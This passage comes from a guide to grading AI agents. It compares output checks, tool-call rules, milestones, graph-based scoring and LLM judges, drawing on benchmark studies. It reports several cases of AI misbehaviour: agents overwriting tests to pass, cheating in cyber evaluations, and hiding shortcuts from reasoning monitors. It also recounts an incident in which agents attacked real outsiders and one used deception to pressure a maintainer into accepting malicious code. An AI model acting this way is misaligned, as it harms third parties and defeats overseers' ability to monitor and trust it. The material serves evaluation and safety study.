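Tests pass bad code when they don't exercise enough of it. According to Zhu and colleagues, who draw on earlier research, 24% of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard were wrong because the tests missed important edge cases. They found a larger problem in KernelBench, where agents write programs for graphics chips. Its grader ran each program on random numbers and compared the results with those of a correct program. Because it never varied the shape of the data or its layout in memory, it overestimated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. In SWE-Lancer, agents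 could overwrite the test files, so an agent could replace every test with one that always passes and score 100% without solving any task.

#### Code that passes the tests but that maintainers would reject

Even a good set of tests checks only whether the code works. Maintainers also care whether it is readable and follows the project's conventions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents as they would any proposed change. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

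Maintainers disagree with each other and with their own past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers, who didn't know which changes came from AI, accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rates were about 24 percentage points below the test scores. They rejected some changes over style, but others because the code didn't fix the problem or broke something else.

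The agents had one attempt and, unlike a human programmer, no chance to respond to comments, so METR doesn't conclude that they were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old. The gap between the two graders still matters for a release claim. Tests are enough if a team promises "fixes that pass our tests", but if it promises "changes our engineers will accept", it needs engineers to review at least a sample.

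#### Correct code that fails the tests

OpenAI looked for tests that reject correct solutions in 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task didn't mention, so a working solution with a differently named function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task didn't mention.

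OpenAI deliberately chose hard problems, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That share is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests and found a valid one on only 1 of 27 problems, which suggests the fault is less common, though the sample is small.

Repairing the tests would not fix another weakness of the benchmark, which is that its problems and solutions are public and models have seen them in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task for some problems. A model that has memorized a solution can also pass a flawed test that a programmer working only from the task description would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning recalled a parameter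 that the hidden tests required but the task didn't clearly ask for.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. In the audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with a final human check found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A company choosing a coding agent should treat a high score on either benchmark as weak evidence, and write its own tasks and keep them private.

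### Checks to run on any output grader

A few cheap checks would have caught many of these faults before any agent took the test.

A reference solution, a known good answer to the case, must pass the grader. It might be a series of tool calls that ends in one refund of $42. If it fails, either the task is impossible or the grader is wrong. In an example Anthropic gives from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the task asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests looked in one particular place. If a frontier model scores 0% on a task over many runs, Anthropic first suspects that the task is broken.

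Checking that a reference solution passes the grader is weak evidence when both have the same origin. The original programmer's fix passes the SWE-bench tests because the programmer wrote the fix and the tests together. τ-bench builds its expected database from its own list of correct actions, so the wrong actions on that list also pass. The team should have someone solve each case from the policy without seeing the answer key. If a case has more than one good solution, the team should also run a second, different-looking one through the grader.

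**An agent that does nothing must fail.** In the shop's 12 cases where someone asks about another customer's order, the correct number of refunds is zero. A grader that checked only refunds would pass a silent agent on all 12, so the team also requires either a reply that declines the request or an escalation to staff. Refusing is correct in these cases, so an agent that refuses everyone would still pass them, but it would fail every case with a valid claim. The team would notice this by looking at the results for each type of request separately.

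Anthropic considers a task good if two experts in the field, working independently, would agree on whether a given run passed. Suppose a customer reports a broken lamp 29 days after delivery but sends the photo on day 32, and the policy allows 30 days. One supervisor would pay and another would refuse. Whichever answer the team marks as correct, the grader will fail some runs that a sensible colleague would have passed. The shop has to decide what its policy means before it can use the case, and it will need that answer for real customers anyway.

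## Grading the trajectory: rules, references and step-by-step judges

An output grader passes all 50 runs in which the refund agent paid correctly but skipped the eligibility check. To catch them, a grader has to compare the agent's steps with something. It might use a list of expected tool calls, a set of rules, a list of milestones or a collection of earlier successful runs. The grader might also be a language model given the shop's policy.

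The kettle run shows what each method can catch. The agent made five tool calls, from the customer search to the reply. It skipped the eligibility check, a sixth call that the shop's procedure requires before the refund.

### Matching calls against a reference list

In the simplest method, someone lists the tool calls that a good run would make, and code compares the run with that list. The team chooses how strict the comparison is. Exact-order matching requires the same calls in the same sequence, while any-order matching ignores the sequence. Subset matching either requires every listed call to appear in the run and allows extra ones, or requires every call in the run to be on the list and allows listed calls to be missing.

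Here is how four runs of the kettle case fare against the six-call list:

| Run | Exact order | Any order | All listed calls present | No unlisted calls | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the eligibility check | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Reads the policy before anything else | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Looks up the order twice | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
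| Checks eligibility after paying | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

None of the four methods grades every run correctly. The exact-order method fails two good runs, and the other three pass an agent that checks eligibility after the money has been sent.

A team can also turn the comparison into a score. Recall is the share of listed calls that the run made, and precision is the share of the run's calls that are on the list. The F1 score combines them:

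F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The kettle run has a recall of 5/6 and a precision of 5/5, so its F1 is 0.91, which would pass a threshold of 0.9. F1 weights all missing calls equally, so skipping the eligibility check lowers the score no more than skipping the policy page.

Code that compares only the names of the tools an agent calls will accept a $420 refund for a $42 kettle, while code that requires every argument to match exactly will reject an agent that searches for the customer by name instead of by email address. Setting a tolerance for each argument avoids both problems. In Anthropic's sample test for a refund task, the refund call may have any amount up to $100.

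This method costs almost nothing to run, but the shop would have to write a list for each of its 200 cases and update the lists whenever a tool or the policy changed.

### Rules that leave the route open

The two good runs that fail exact-order matching show why Anthropic calls tests of a fixed sequence brittle. Its engineers say it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took, so that agents don't fail for being creative. The problem gets worse as models improve, because a better agent may differ more from a list written with an older one in mind.

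However, the shop's eligibility check is compulsory, and Anthropic's sample refund test also requires calls that verify the customer's identity, process the refund and send a confirmation. So a team can reject fixed sequences and still require particular steps.

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) bases its grading method on this distinction. It tests agents that answer questions from company records. For each question, a "contract" sets out what the agent must check, which evidence it may use, and which time and access limits apply, but not the route it must take. If an agent reports that nobody wrote a review of an incident, it must have searched the places where a review would be. If the question is what an employee could have known on March 5, the agent must not rely on a document from March 12, even if that leads to a true answer.

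The shop can write its own constraints as three kinds of rule:

1. Something must happen. Every run ends with a reply to the customer or an escalation.
2. Something must not happen. The agent never refunds an order that belongs to someone other than the person writing.
3. Something must happen first. Before any refund, the eligibility tool has returned "eligible" for the same order.

Code can check the third rule in one pass through the trajectory. It keeps a list of the orders that the eligibility tool has approved. Each time it reaches a refund call, it looks for the refunded order on the list and records a fault if the order isn't there. In the kettle run, the list is empty when the code reaches the refund, so it records a fault at that step. It also gives the correct verdict on the other three runs in the table.

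The wording of the rule matters. If it left out "for the same order", an agent could check one order, refund another and still pass. If it ignored the check's result, an agent could learn from the check that the warehouse had already sent a replacement, refund the order anyway and still pass. If it required an eligibility check in every run, it would fail an agent that rightly declined a request about another customer's order without checking eligibility.

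Rules take little work, because one set covers all 200 cases and code applies it instantly. They also give the same trajectory the same verdict every time. Flynt points out that a change in the score between two versions of an agent therefore comes from the agent and not from the grader, though runs of an unchanged agent can still differ by chance.

The main weakness of rules is that they catch only the faults someone anticipated. Flynt's software drafts each contract from an agent's observed behavior, and a person then corrects the draft. If the shop drafted its contract from the kettle run, the draft would lack the eligibility check, and the reviewer would have to notice the omission.

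Generic rules that flag suspicious text in tool results, such as error messages, miss even more. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such rules in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*. The rules flagged something in 25 of 44 failed runs on one set of tasks, but in only 9 of 29 on another, which simulated a shop. In one shop run, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose but keep the rest of the order. The shop could cancel only whole orders, so the agent cancelled everything. No tool reported an error, because the cancellation worked as designed.

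To catch this, a grader would have to compare what the customer agreed to with what the agent did. That is hard to do in code, because customers can express agreement in many ways.

### Milestones and partial credit

Milestones measure how far a run got. The team lists the intermediate results that matter and gives each a weight. The score is the weight of the milestones the run reached divided by the total weight. For the kettle case, the milestones might be finding the right customer, finding the right order, reading the policy, confirming eligibility, refunding $42 and telling the customer the outcome. With equal weights, the kettle run scores 5/6, or 0.83.

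Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. An agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but can't complete the refund is better than one that fails immediately, and a pass/fail grade hides the difference. Milestones, such as verifying the customer, can also show developers where runs tend to stop. Each milestone is a result, not a particular tool call, so an agent can reach it by any route.

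Partial credit is much less suitable for deciding a release. Suppose that in another run the agent checks eligibility, the refund tool breaks, and the agent truthfully tells the customer that the money hasn't gone out yet. The agent broke no rule, but this run also reaches five of the six milestones and scores 0.83, the same as a run that skipped only the eligibility check. Across the 1,000 runs, the 50 skipped checks would lower the average milestone score by only 0.8 percentage points, while they would lower the success rate under the shop's rule by 5 points. The shop could give the eligibility check more weight, but it would then have to decide how many other milestones the check should count for.

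The work of grading each run depends on the milestones. Code can check whether the agent found the right order, but judging whether it explained the outcome clearly may require a person or an LLM judge. Someone also has to write milestones for each type of request, and those for granting a refund don't suit a case where the agent should refuse one.

### A graph built from successful runs

A team can also grade a run by comparing it with successful ones. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems graded with software tests. The system compares each run with a graph of several successful solutions to the same problem.

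AgentLens first labels every step as exploration (reading and searching), implementation (editing code), verification (running tests and rereading edited files) or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The labels depend on what has already happened in the run. For example, opening a file before any edit is exploration, but reopening it after editing it is verification. Sahoo and colleagues had five software engineers and two language models label 200 steps independently. The AgentLens rules matched the consensus label on 93.8% of the 192 steps where these annotators reached one.

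AgentLens then merges successful runs into a graph called a prefix tree acceptor. Runs that begin the same way share a path until they differ, so each route from start to finish is one known solution. Two steps count as the same if, for example, they have identical content, work on the same function, or touch overlapping lines of a file. Sahoo and colleagues built each graph from five passing runs, excluding the run they were scoring.

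AgentLens scores a run on four signals:

| Signal | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | F1 score from the steps of the closest known route that the run matches in order, and the share of its own steps that match | 0.20 |
| Set coverage | Share of all steps in the graph that the run matches, in any order | 0.15 |
| Coherence | How steadily the run moves forward through the stages | 0.30 |
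| Temporal profile | How closely the mix of stages in the early, middle and late parts of the run resembles the graph's | 0.35 |

Each signal runs from 0 to 100, and the combined score is their weighted sum. Coherence has the most distinctive formula:

coherence = (forward moves + confirmations) ÷ (forward moves + confirmations + backward moves) × (1 − blind retries ÷ all moves)

A move is the change from one step to the next. A move from exploration to implementation is forward, a move from verification back to exploration is backward, and a move to orchestration is a confirmation. A blind retry repeats much the same action without working out why it failed. The result, between 0 and 1, is multiplied by 100.

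Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights by trying many combinations on 278 separate runs and keeping the one that best separated passing runs from failing ones. The weights therefore reflect which signals help predict success and do not show which faults would do the most harm.

AgentLens sorts runs into tiers using a second score, which has different components from the first. Passing runs are "Ideal" at 70 or above, "Solid" from 47 up to 70, and "Lucky" below 47. Failing runs are "Partial-fail" at 40 or above and "Off-track" below that. The cutoff of 47 comes from the first score, where 46.4 best separated passing from failing runs. Sahoo and colleagues rounded it up and applied it to the second score, so the "Lucky" cutoff is more of a convention than a measured boundary. In their study, 10.7% of passing runs were "Lucky".

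The shop could adapt this method to refunds. Suppose it labels the searches, the policy reading and the eligibility check as exploration, the refund as implementation and the reply as orchestration. Suppose also that every run in the graph made the same six calls in the same order. The kettle run would then get this tier score:

| Part of the tier score | Weight | Kettle run | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
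| Coverage of the closest route | 0.25 | 83 | 20.8 |
| Coherence | 0.25 | 100 | 25.0 |
| Share of the route's stages reached | 0.18 | 100 | 18.0 |
| Similarity of the order of stages | 0.12 | 83 | 10.0 |
| Structural alignment | 0.10 | 91 | 9.1 |
| Passed the output test | 0.10 | 100 | 10.0 |
| Total | | | 92.9 |

AgentLens measures how orderly and economical a run is, which is useful for grading a coding agent that might stumble on a fix by trial and error. But it has no way to mark a step as compulsory. A run that skipped a compulsory check, one of six steps, would still score well within the "Ideal" tier if it never went backwards or repeated itself.

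The graph can also contain the fault the shop wants to find. Of the 940 runs with the right end state, 50 skipped the check. If those 50 were spread at random, a graph built from five passing runs would include at least one of them about 24% of the time (1 − (890/940)⁵). If it did, the kettle run would match a known route perfectly. To prevent this, the shop would have to apply its rules first and build the graph only from runs that pass them.

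Scoring takes little compute, since AgentLens makes no language model calls and runs on an ordinary computer. Most of the effort goes into collecting successful runs. Thirteen of the 60 programming problems had fewer than five passing runs and so got no graph, which makes the method unavailable for many of the hardest problems. The shop would need more runs, because it ran each case five times and so has at most four others to compare each run with.

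AgentLens can also mark down a good solution because it is unusual. Sahoo and colleagues classed 15 of the 122 "Lucky" runs as valid approaches that weren't in the graph. The scores also depend on which runs are used to build the graph. For one problem, they built graphs from ten selections of runs, merging the runs in each selection in every possible order. The selection explained 64% of the variation in scores and the order explained the rest.

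### An LLM judge that checks every step

An LLM judge can answer questions that are hard to check with code, such as whether the customer agreed to cancel the whole order. It needs the trajectory, the shop's policy and a list of questions. In the step-by-step version, a program calls the judge once for each step and gives it the policy and the record up to that point. The judge decides whether the policy allowed the step and whether the agent had the information it needed. The run fails if the judge finds a fault in any step.

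The kettle run is hard for this method because the fault is a missing step. Searching for the customer, reading the policy and refunding a damaged kettle each look sensible on their own, so the judge has to notice at the refund that the agent never called the eligibility tool. It might also mistake the agent's written remark that nine days is within the limit for the eligibility check. The shop can ask the judge a more specific question: "Before this refund, did the agent call the eligibility tool for this order, and what did the tool return?" But a rule in code can answer a question that precise more cheaply and reliably.

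Anthropic recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, so that it doesn't invent a verdict. It also suggests grading each quality with a separate judge.

Separate judges and step-by-step checks both add to the cost. If each call includes the whole record so far, the text the judge processes grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A six-step run requires processing the equivalent of 21 steps (1 + 2 + … + 6), and a 50-step run requires 1,275. Reusing text the judge has already processed can lower the price, but long runs remain expensive.

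Phan and colleagues designed LiteTrajEval to avoid this. Code first shortens the record to at most 50,000 characters, keeping more of the steps that its rules flagged as suspicious. The judge model then reads the shortened record in a single call and returns scores, a list of suspected faulty steps and an explanation. Phan and colleagues compared LiteTrajEval with AgentRx, an earlier method that makes several calls per run, on 73 failed runs with the same judge model. LiteTrajEval cost $0.42 in total and took about half an hour, while AgentRx cost $2.46 and took almost four and a half hours. At those rates, grading the shop's 1,000 runs would cost about $6 or $34, though refund runs are shorter and should cost less. Either amount is small for a release decision, so the saving matters most to teams that grade thousands of runs every day.

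Shortening the record can remove evidence. LiteTrajEval keeps the most text from steps where something visibly went wrong, but a skipped eligibility check produces no error message, so nothing would mark the kettle refund as suspicious.

A judge can also find a real fault but miss the one that mattered, which could lead a developer to fix the wrong problem. In the run with the garden hose, AgentRx flagged as the cause a step in which the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message. The policy forbids this, but the violation didn't cause the lost order. LiteTrajEval identified the steps in which the agent wrongly told the customer that it could cancel just the hose and then cancelled everything.

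False alarms add up over steps as they do over separate checks. A judge that flags 1% of faultless steps, each independently, would fail about 6% of faultless six-step runs. Among the shop's 890 clean runs, that is about 52 false alarms, roughly as many as the 50 runs that really skipped the check. The same judge would fail about 40% of faultless 50-step runs. A team therefore needs to measure the judge's errors on whole runs as well as on single steps.

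Researchers studied step-by-step feedback earlier in mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on a model's steps with feedback on its final answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) then showed, according to Flynt's summary, that feedback on answers alone can reward wrong reasoning that happens to reach the right result.

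### Grading written reasoning or only actions

A team has to decide whether the model's written reasoning should affect the verdict or whether only tool calls and messages should count.

The shop's release claim is about the agent's actions. If a customer ends up with the price of two kettles, that is the result of a refund call, whatever the agent wrote before making it. Written reasoning may also misrepresent how the model reached its decision, which is why Flynt's method ignores it.

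Reasoning can still help explain a fault. Anthropic's alignment researchers say that a model that fails to recognize a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognizes it and goes ahead anyway. They use the model's written reasoning to distinguish the two cases, but treat it cautiously and also examine how nearby runs behaved. The shop could do the same with its 50 skipped checks. If the agent kept writing that a delivery within 30 days made the order eligible, it probably misunderstood the eligibility tool's purpose, and clearer instructions might fix that. If it wrote that it was skipping the check to save time, the shop would have a more serious problem.

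OpenAI researchers found in *CoT Monitoring* that a model reading an agent's reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT) can effectively detect when the agent exploits a flaw in its task. They also tried rewarding agents in training for reasoning that the monitor approved of. A little of this training made agents more capable and better behaved, but too much taught them to write reasoning that hid their intentions while they continued to exploit flaws at a significant rate.

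Google reported a similar effect in October 2026, after a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to a model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the safety work on Google's new model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. To estimate the effect of such a penalty, Google analysed a small training run outside any production model. Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. A reader relying on the reasoning would have seen a large improvement.

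In the model's solutions, however, features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to write less about its shortcuts.

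Other training pressures can also make reasoning harder to read. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes a model that had to track a series of coin flips. When training penalised long reasoning, the model switched to abbreviations that readers could not interpret with confidence.

The Google result is about training, and reading a trajectory doesn't change the model that produced it, so the shop has no reason to stop reading reasoning in its tests. The figures also come from one small run, and they don't predict how often another model hides its shortcuts. But they show that suspicious reasoning can decline while the behaviour itself increases. The team should investigate any admission it finds in the reasoning, but it learns little from finding none, especially if it rents the model and doesn't know how the supplier trained it.

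Evidence on whether models can deliberately disguise their reasoning is mixed. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports tests in which models had to follow instructions about the reasoning itself, such as avoiding a particular word. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in 0.3% of cases when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long, and most of the other models tested stayed below 10%. However, Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has much stronger control. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator thezvi concludes from Google's report that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, although doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks.

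A team can also recreate the training problem on a small scale. If the shop rewrites the agent's instructions many times and always keeps the version with the cleanest reasoning, it may choose the version whose reasoning reveals least about its faults. Google's stated policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their results as a training signal. The shop can follow the same principle by using its rules on tool calls to choose which version to keep, and reading the reasoning only to find out why a run broke them.

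## What each kind of grading misses, and when to use which

The shop graded the refund agent's runs both ways, and 50 of the 940 runs that passed output grading (5.3%) contained a silent fault. Researchers have made similar comparisons on public benchmarks and found shares between about 11% and 78%. The shares vary so much partly because the models differ and partly because each team's stricter grader counts different things as faults.

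These shares mean little until someone looks at the faults and judges whether they would matter in use. Suppose that 2% of the roughly 500 customers a month who would get an unchecked refund had already received a replacement. The shop would pay ten refunds a month that it didn't owe, which would be a small loss if it sold kettles but a large one if it sold laptops.

### Successful customer-service runs that contained violations

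Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, graded runs on τ-bench a second time, after the benchmark's own output check. Three models attempted every shop and airline task four times. A GPT-5 judge then read the policy, the correct answer and the full record of each run, and looked for six kinds of violation:

- actions that broke the policy
- false statements about the policy
- claims that didn't match what the agent had done
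- prices, dates or other data that differed from what the tools had returned
- disregard for the customer's stated wishes
- questions left unanswered

Cao and colleagues call this method Procedure-Aware Evaluation. It counts a run as a success only if the run passes τ-bench and has none of these violations.

| Model | Tasks | Success on τ-bench | Success without a violation | Share of successes with a violation |
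|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking under the original rule but lower under the stricter one. GPT-5 passed all four attempts on 58% of the shop tasks, but did so without a violation on only 24%.

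These figures depend on the judge. Cao and colleagues checked 150 randomly chosen faults it had reported and agreed with 89.3% of them. They also read all 131 airline runs that τ-bench had passed and the judge had flagged, and found a real violation in 124. Both checks cover only what the judge reported, so they don't show how many violations it missed. All three models are at least about a year old, and newer ones may break fewer rules.

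Some of the violations would clearly hurt customers. A Mistral agent told a customer that a cabin upgrade would cost $69, got a yes, and charged $209. τ-bench passed the run because the answer key expected the upgrade and didn't cover the price the customer had agreed to. A Kimi agent told a customer that a flight left at 5 p.m. when the tool had returned 11 p.m. A GPT-5 agent found that a customer who said she was a Gold member was a regular one. It then passed the case to a human colleague with a summary that called her a Gold member, so the colleague might have paid her compensation she wasn't owed.

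Cao and colleagues picked most of these cases because they were the most dangerous. Other violations were minor, such as handing a customer to a colleague before answering a question. In several runs the agent wasn't at fault, because the simulated customer agreed to an action and ended the conversation in the same message, which left the agent no turn in which to act. The method treats every violation as equally disqualifying, which they list as a limitation. The 27% for GPT-5 is therefore the share of successes with any violation, and the share with a serious one must be lower.

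Many of the violations were false statements rather than wrong actions. In 22 of the 36 flagged Kimi runs, the agent misdescribed the policy. A grader that reads only the agent's messages can compare them with the policy, but it can't tell that a 5 p.m. departure time is wrong without the tool result in the trajectory. The team could catch some of these faults with less work by adding the correct price and departure time to the answer key. A better output check would therefore close part of the gap between the two success rates.

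### Business tasks graded by the reply alone

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a paper by three Salesforce researchers, measures what happens when a grader looks only at what the agent tells the customer. Its benchmark has 555 simulated tasks in nine areas of business, including payments, travel and customer support. Each task has its own checks, which may cover required tool calls, their arguments and order, the reply, the end state, and things the agent must not do. A run succeeds only if it passes every check for its task.

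Sixteen models scored between 64.3% and 83.6% under this rule. For four of them, Banerjee and colleagues also calculated scores from the reply checks alone, using a fixed LLM judge to read the replies. These scores were 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points higher.

The calculation counts 153 of the 555 tasks as passes because they have no reply check. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 371 of the other 402, which brings its total to 524 passes (94.4%), against 464 (83.6%) under the full rule. A company that graded by replies would presumably write a reply check for every task and catch some of the failures this calculation misses. The 11-point gap would therefore be a poor estimate of the error elsewhere.

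Most of the gap comes from the check on required tool calls, which alone turned 45 to 50 passes into failures. These faults would usually matter, because the required call is often what the customer asked for, such as a payment or a booking. An end-state check could catch many of them too, but only 200 of the 555 tasks have one, so on most tasks the tool calls are the main evidence that anything happened. An agent that got the same result with a tool that wasn't on the list would fail such a task. The study is stronger evidence against trusting what an agent says than for grading every step.

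In one run in the study, only the end-state check caught the agent's mistake. A customer asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to take a $15.50 payment, and the agent took it, sent a receipt, awarded 155 loyalty points and logged the transaction. When the customer pressed for timestamps and other details that the tools hadn't returned, the agent wrongly said that it had made up its earlier results and repeated the whole procedure. The checks on required calls, arguments, order and reply all passed, but the end-state check failed because the customer had 310 points instead of 155.

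The refund shop could make the same mistake with its trajectory rule. An agent that checks eligibility and then refunds the kettle twice has followed the rule, because the check came before both refunds. The shop needs the end-state check to catch the extra $42.

Grading only for forbidden behaviour is also misleading. In CRM-Agent-Bench, 165 tasks include something the agent must not do, such as changing another customer's record. Across sixteen models, 91.2% of the runs on these tasks avoided everything forbidden, but only 66.8% also completed the task. Nemotron Super 3 120B avoided forbidden behaviour most often, in 95.2% of its runs on these tasks, but ranked 14th overall. An agent that does less has fewer chances to break a rule, so a team that chose its agent by violations alone could pick one that rarely completes its tasks.

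The benchmark also fails a run in which the agent attempts a forbidden action and the tool refuses it. Output grading can't detect the attempt because the end state is unchanged. Whether the attempt matters depends on how reliably the tool refuses such actions. If the shop's refund tool rejects every overpayment, the shop loses no money when the agent attempts one. But the attempt is a warning that the agent would overpay through any route the shop hadn't blocked.

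### Coding runs that passed by luck

Sahoo and colleagues looked for weak processes behind passing code, using their AgentLens system, which compares each run with a graph of earlier successful runs. Of the 1,815 runs they scored, by eight models on 47 programming problems, 1,136 passed the tests. AgentLens rated 229 of these "Ideal", 785 "Solid" and 122 (10.7%) "Lucky". It also sorted the lucky runs into five types, which differ greatly in how much they would matter:

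| What happened in the run | Runs | Would it matter in use? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tried similar edits until one worked | 42 | It wastes time and money, and does harm if the attempts have effects outside the test |
| The agent made a partial fix that the tests didn't catch | 41 | Yes, because part of the bug remains |
| The agent made a quick fix and never tested it | 19 | The fix passed this time, but the habit is risky |
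| The agent used a valid approach that wasn't in the graph | 15 | No |
| The agent searched at great length without focus | 5 | It wastes time and money |

The 41 partial fixes, 3.6% of the passing runs, are the most serious for whoever uses the code. Their faults are in the output, so stronger tests would catch them without trajectory grading. AgentLens assigns the types automatically, from signals such as the length of the run and how much of the known solutions it covers, so it could label a small but complete fix as partial.

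The share of lucky passes ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Ranking the models by process quality instead of pass rate moved Claude Opus 4.6 from third to sixth and GPT-4o from last to third, even though GPT-4o passed only 34.9% of its runs. The quality ranking covers only the runs that passed, so GPT-4o could have ranked high because it passed mainly the problems that were easy to solve neatly. Sahoo and colleagues tested this on the 22 problems that all eight models had solved, and the order didn't change. GPT-4o still fails too often to be released as a coding agent. A quality ranking is more useful for choosing between models with similar pass rates, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

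How much it matters that an agent succeeded by luck depends on the effects of its failed attempts. A coding agent that tries ten edits in a private copy of a project only increases the cost of the run. A refund agent that found the right order by refunding one after another until the customer was satisfied would also make several wrong payments.

An agent can also pass by cheating. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of how well models can carry out cyberattacks.

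### Good runs that graders reject

Graders also fail runs that deserve to pass. For example, in one τ²-bench task, a customer with a basic economy ticket wants to change flights. The airline's policy forbids changes to that class of ticket, so the answer key lists refusal as the correct response. But the policy allows cabin upgrades, and Claude Opus 4.5 used this loophole to upgrade the ticket and then change the flights.

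Output grading wrongly rejected this run because the final database didn't match the key. Checking the run against a list of expected tool calls would have rejected it too. A rule that forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket would have passed it, because the ticket was no longer basic economy when the agent changed the flights. Whether to close this loophole in the policy is the airline's decision, not the grader's.

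Cao and colleagues found a similar problem in a run that passed. A simulated customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel her ticket, which the policy didn't allow. The GPT-5 agent correctly refused to cancel it, move it to another date or add insurance. It then offered her a new booking on the date she wanted for $186, with real flights and correct prices. She accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking. The run passed because the database hadn't changed. If the agent had completed the sale, which the policy permitted, the run would have failed.

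The end-state grader would have penalised the agent for finishing the job, and nobody would have noticed without reading the transcript. Reading trajectories can reveal bad runs that passed the output grader, good runs that failed it, and faulty test cases.

Trajectory graders also flag valid runs. Cao and colleagues read 131 runs by hand and found no real violation in seven. In some of these, the judge had treated two phrases with the same meaning, such as "forfeited" and "non-refundable", as a contradiction. AgentLens's lucky group also wrongly includes 15 valid but unusual runs, which make up 12% of the group.

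### Harm that lies in the steps

An incident at AISI in July 2026 shows the opposite risk, that a task's result reveals almost nothing about the damage the agent may have done on the way. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, staff ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models, in which the agent had to obtain a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In ten of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

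In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used deception to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

A grader that looks only at the result of the challenge, whether the agent obtained the data, would give the same verdict whether the agent stayed inside the simulated network or deceived a stranger. AISI discovered the incident because its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, not through its grading. The staff stopped the runs, then searched the records of every run with automated scans and expert reading.

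The conditions were far from normal use. AISI had switched on internet access, switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but it also acted this way in some runs where it had everything it needed. The incident shows that such behaviour is possible, but the share of runs where it occurred doesn't predict how often it would happen elsewhere.

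In October, AISI (2026) published a further investigation into why the model had behaved this way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* adds that the attack rate didn't fall when the researchers told the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test.

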